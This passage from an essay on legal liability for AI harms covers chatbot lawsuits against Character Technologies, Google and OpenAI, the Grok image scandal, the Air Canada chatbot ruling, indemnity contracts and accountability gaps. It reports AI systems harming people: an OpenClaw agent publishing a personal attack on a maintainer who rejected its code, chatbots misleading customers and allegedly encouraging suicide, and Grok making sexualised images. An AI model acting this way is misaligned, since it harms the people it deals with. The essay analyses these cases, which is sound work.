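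In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. A settlement doesn't decide whether Google was legally responsible, and the courts may not return to that question soon. Other developers have therefore learned only that a claim like Garcia's can survive a motion to dismiss.

### The images made with Grok

In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs on Musk's social network, X. Some of the images showed minors. X responded by warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

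X then limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers. After more criticism, it said it had stopped Grok from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, California's attorney general and the European Commission opened investigations that month.

The people who requested these images deserve much of the blame, and X was right to threaten them with consequences. But the companies could also have prevented many of the images, as their later restriction shows. It took only a few weeks to introduce and did not require knowing who was asking or why. The women in the photographs had not agreed to any terms and could not stop Grok from editing them. Since 2 December, the EU's new ban has required safeguards against such images, so providers can rely much less on warnings to users.

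### The states' case against OpenAI

The attorneys general of eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had brought a similar suit in June.

The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents especially, that its products were safe when they were not. They say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and the states cite the company's admissions about the break-in at Hugging Face.

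This approach avoids two of the difficulties in the Raines' case. A state that accuses a company of misleading consumers doesn't usually have to prove that the product caused a particular death. A user's breach of the terms also matters much less, because the alleged wrong is what OpenAI told people before they used ChatGPT.

The states' case also makes OpenAI's voluntary promises legally important. The states cite two pieces of evidence of a false appearance of safety, an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research and OpenAI's rating of its app as suitable at ages 12 and 13. If they win, developers will have a strong reason to keep their promises but also a reason to make fewer, as they do under California's SB 53. A court could weaken the reason to make fewer promises by also treating silence about a known danger as misleading.

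OpenAI responded that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. The eight states filed separately, although they have the same lawyers and large parts of their complaints are identical. Bernard and Hendrix count nine state courts, including Florida's, that will consider many of the same claims and could reach different answers.

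### When the deployer pays

Deployers have also had to answer for chatbots, though the clearest example involved little money. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline's policy did not allow this, and it refused him the discount. When Moffatt went to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity "responsible for its own actions".

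In February 2024, the tribunal rejected that argument and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a chatbot or an ordinary page, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had pointed out that the correct policy was on another page. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

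Moffatt was in a similar position to the shopper whom Fin misleads about a kettle's guarantee. By the tribunal's reasoning, the retailer would be liable to the shopper, whatever its contract with Intercom says. The decision does not bind other courts. The tribunal also noted that Air Canada had not explained what kind of chatbot it was, so the case doesn't show whether the airline could have passed the cost on to a supplier.

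Whether a deployer can pass on such a cost depends largely on its contracts. The retailer itself would probably have to bear the cost of the kettle, because Intercom gives no warranty or indemnity for Fin's answers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises to defend their customers don't cover injuries either. Anthropic's customers must also defend Anthropic if they break its policy and someone sues.

These promises bind only the companies that make them, so a person who is harmed can still sue either company. Suppose a clinic skips the human review that Anthropic requires, a patient is injured, and a court orders Anthropic to pay $5 million. Anthropic could demand the money from the clinic, but if the clinic had only $1 million, Anthropic would have to pay the other $4 million. Indemnities are therefore most valuable to a developer when its customers are rich or insured.

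Small deployers often can't negotiate better terms. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, argue that suppliers of large models feel little pressure to offer balanced liability clauses because there are so few of them. Switching can mean retesting and rebuilding a product, so a deployer may accept a bad clause even when other suppliers are available.

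### Passing the injured person along

An injured person may also struggle to find out whom to sue. Hopkins and colleagues describe a "nobody's fault" environment, in which the deployer blames a change to the model and the developer blames how the deployer used it. The injured person may be sent from one support desk to another.

They illustrate this with an invented hospital case. One company's software transcribes what doctors dictate, and another company's model uses the resulting records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An update improves the transcription overall but makes it worse at certain medical terms spoken in particular accents. The sepsis model then underestimates some patients' risk, and doctors respond too slowly. Several hospitals drop the sepsis model, although its maker changed nothing and may not know that the transcription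 company exists.

Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four remedies and consider how market structure affects each. The table compares two of the markets they discuss.

| Remedy | One company supplies every part | Separate companies compete |
|---|---|---|
| Recourse: the harm stops | The hospital may have to give up the whole package | The hospital can change sepsis models, but the new one may use the same faulty transcripts |
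| Repair: someone corrects the harm | One company can fix every part, but according to its own priorities | Difficult if the companies don't know about one another |
| Reparation: the victim gets compensation | The supplier has little reason to admit fault and can blame the hospital's set-up | Fairly simple if someone can trace the fault |
| Prevention: it doesn't happen again | The supplier can test its updates and release them gradually | The companies need shared standards, which competition may encourage them to adopt |

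Neither market is clearly better for patients. A single supplier has more power to fix the problem, but separate companies are easier to replace. The analysis is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how often each outcome occurs. It does suggest a simple precaution: hospitals could require suppliers to tell them about updates and keep the previous version available, so that they could switch back while the companies argued about who was at fault.

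### Can there really be no one to blame?

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue that some arrangements of people, institutions and AI make accountability impossible unless the arrangement changes. They reviewed 15 papers and reanalysed 27 interviews with AI professionals, and derived 20 conditions that can produce this result. These include supply chains that spread responsibility between organisations, disclaimers that deflect blame, and people who are formally responsible for a system but have no authority to intervene. One engineer compared AI developers with an aircraft maker that blames its supplier, and imagined them saying "I am just using someone else's component."

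They applied the 20 conditions to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had a human-sounding name, a blog and accounts on GitHub and X. For more than a week, nobody could identify the person running it. OpenClaw's licence disclaims all liability, and its developers have no central way to switch an agent off.

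Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of the 20 conditions in this case, but that number is less informative than it appears because several conditions concern the AI itself, such as its lack of legal personhood or its inability to learn from punishment. ChatGPT would meet those too, yet the Raines could still identify a company to sue. As one interviewee said, people bitten by a dog sue its owner, and the OpenClaw case was different because nobody could find the AI's owner.

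Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that most of the conditions can in principle be overcome, and suggest making people liable regardless of fault or restricting AI in some settings. Liability regardless of fault would not have helped Shambaugh while the agent's operator was anonymous. Sites such as GitHub could require people to register the agents they run, and could disclose an operator's identity if the agent harms someone. Operators who wanted to cause harm might register under false names, but careless ones would be much easier to find.

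### What the courts have yet to decide

Lawyers for several of the families suing OpenAI told the California court that there was a "paucity of appellate authority" on harm from chatbots. The main gaps are these:

- **Whether a chatbot's words are a product or speech.** Judge Conway's ruling was preliminary, and the settlement ended the case before a higher court could review it. If appeal courts decide that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, many claims about defective design could fail.
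- **Whether breaking the terms matters.** A court could reject OpenAI's argument entirely, or let a jury reduce the compensation because of the user's conduct. It might also treat a 16-year-old differently from an adult.
- **What a developer must do about a dangerous user.** The Florida State University case could help to settle when a company has to act on what its monitoring finds, and whether it owes anything to people the user might hurt.
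- **Who answers for an agent.** In a ruling reported by Techdirt in August 2026, a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, held that under the main American hacking law a person gains access to a computer, not the AI agent they use. It is harder to say which person that is when one company trained the model, another built the agent and a customer gave it a vague instruction.

The cases also reveal little about long supply chains. OpenAI and xAI were sued over models they had built themselves and that they or their sister companies offered to the public. Google was the only separate supplier, and it settled. None of these cases decides whether a developer is liable when it only sold API access to the company that caused the harm, or when a stranger downloaded its model's weights, removed the refusals and used the model to hurt someone.
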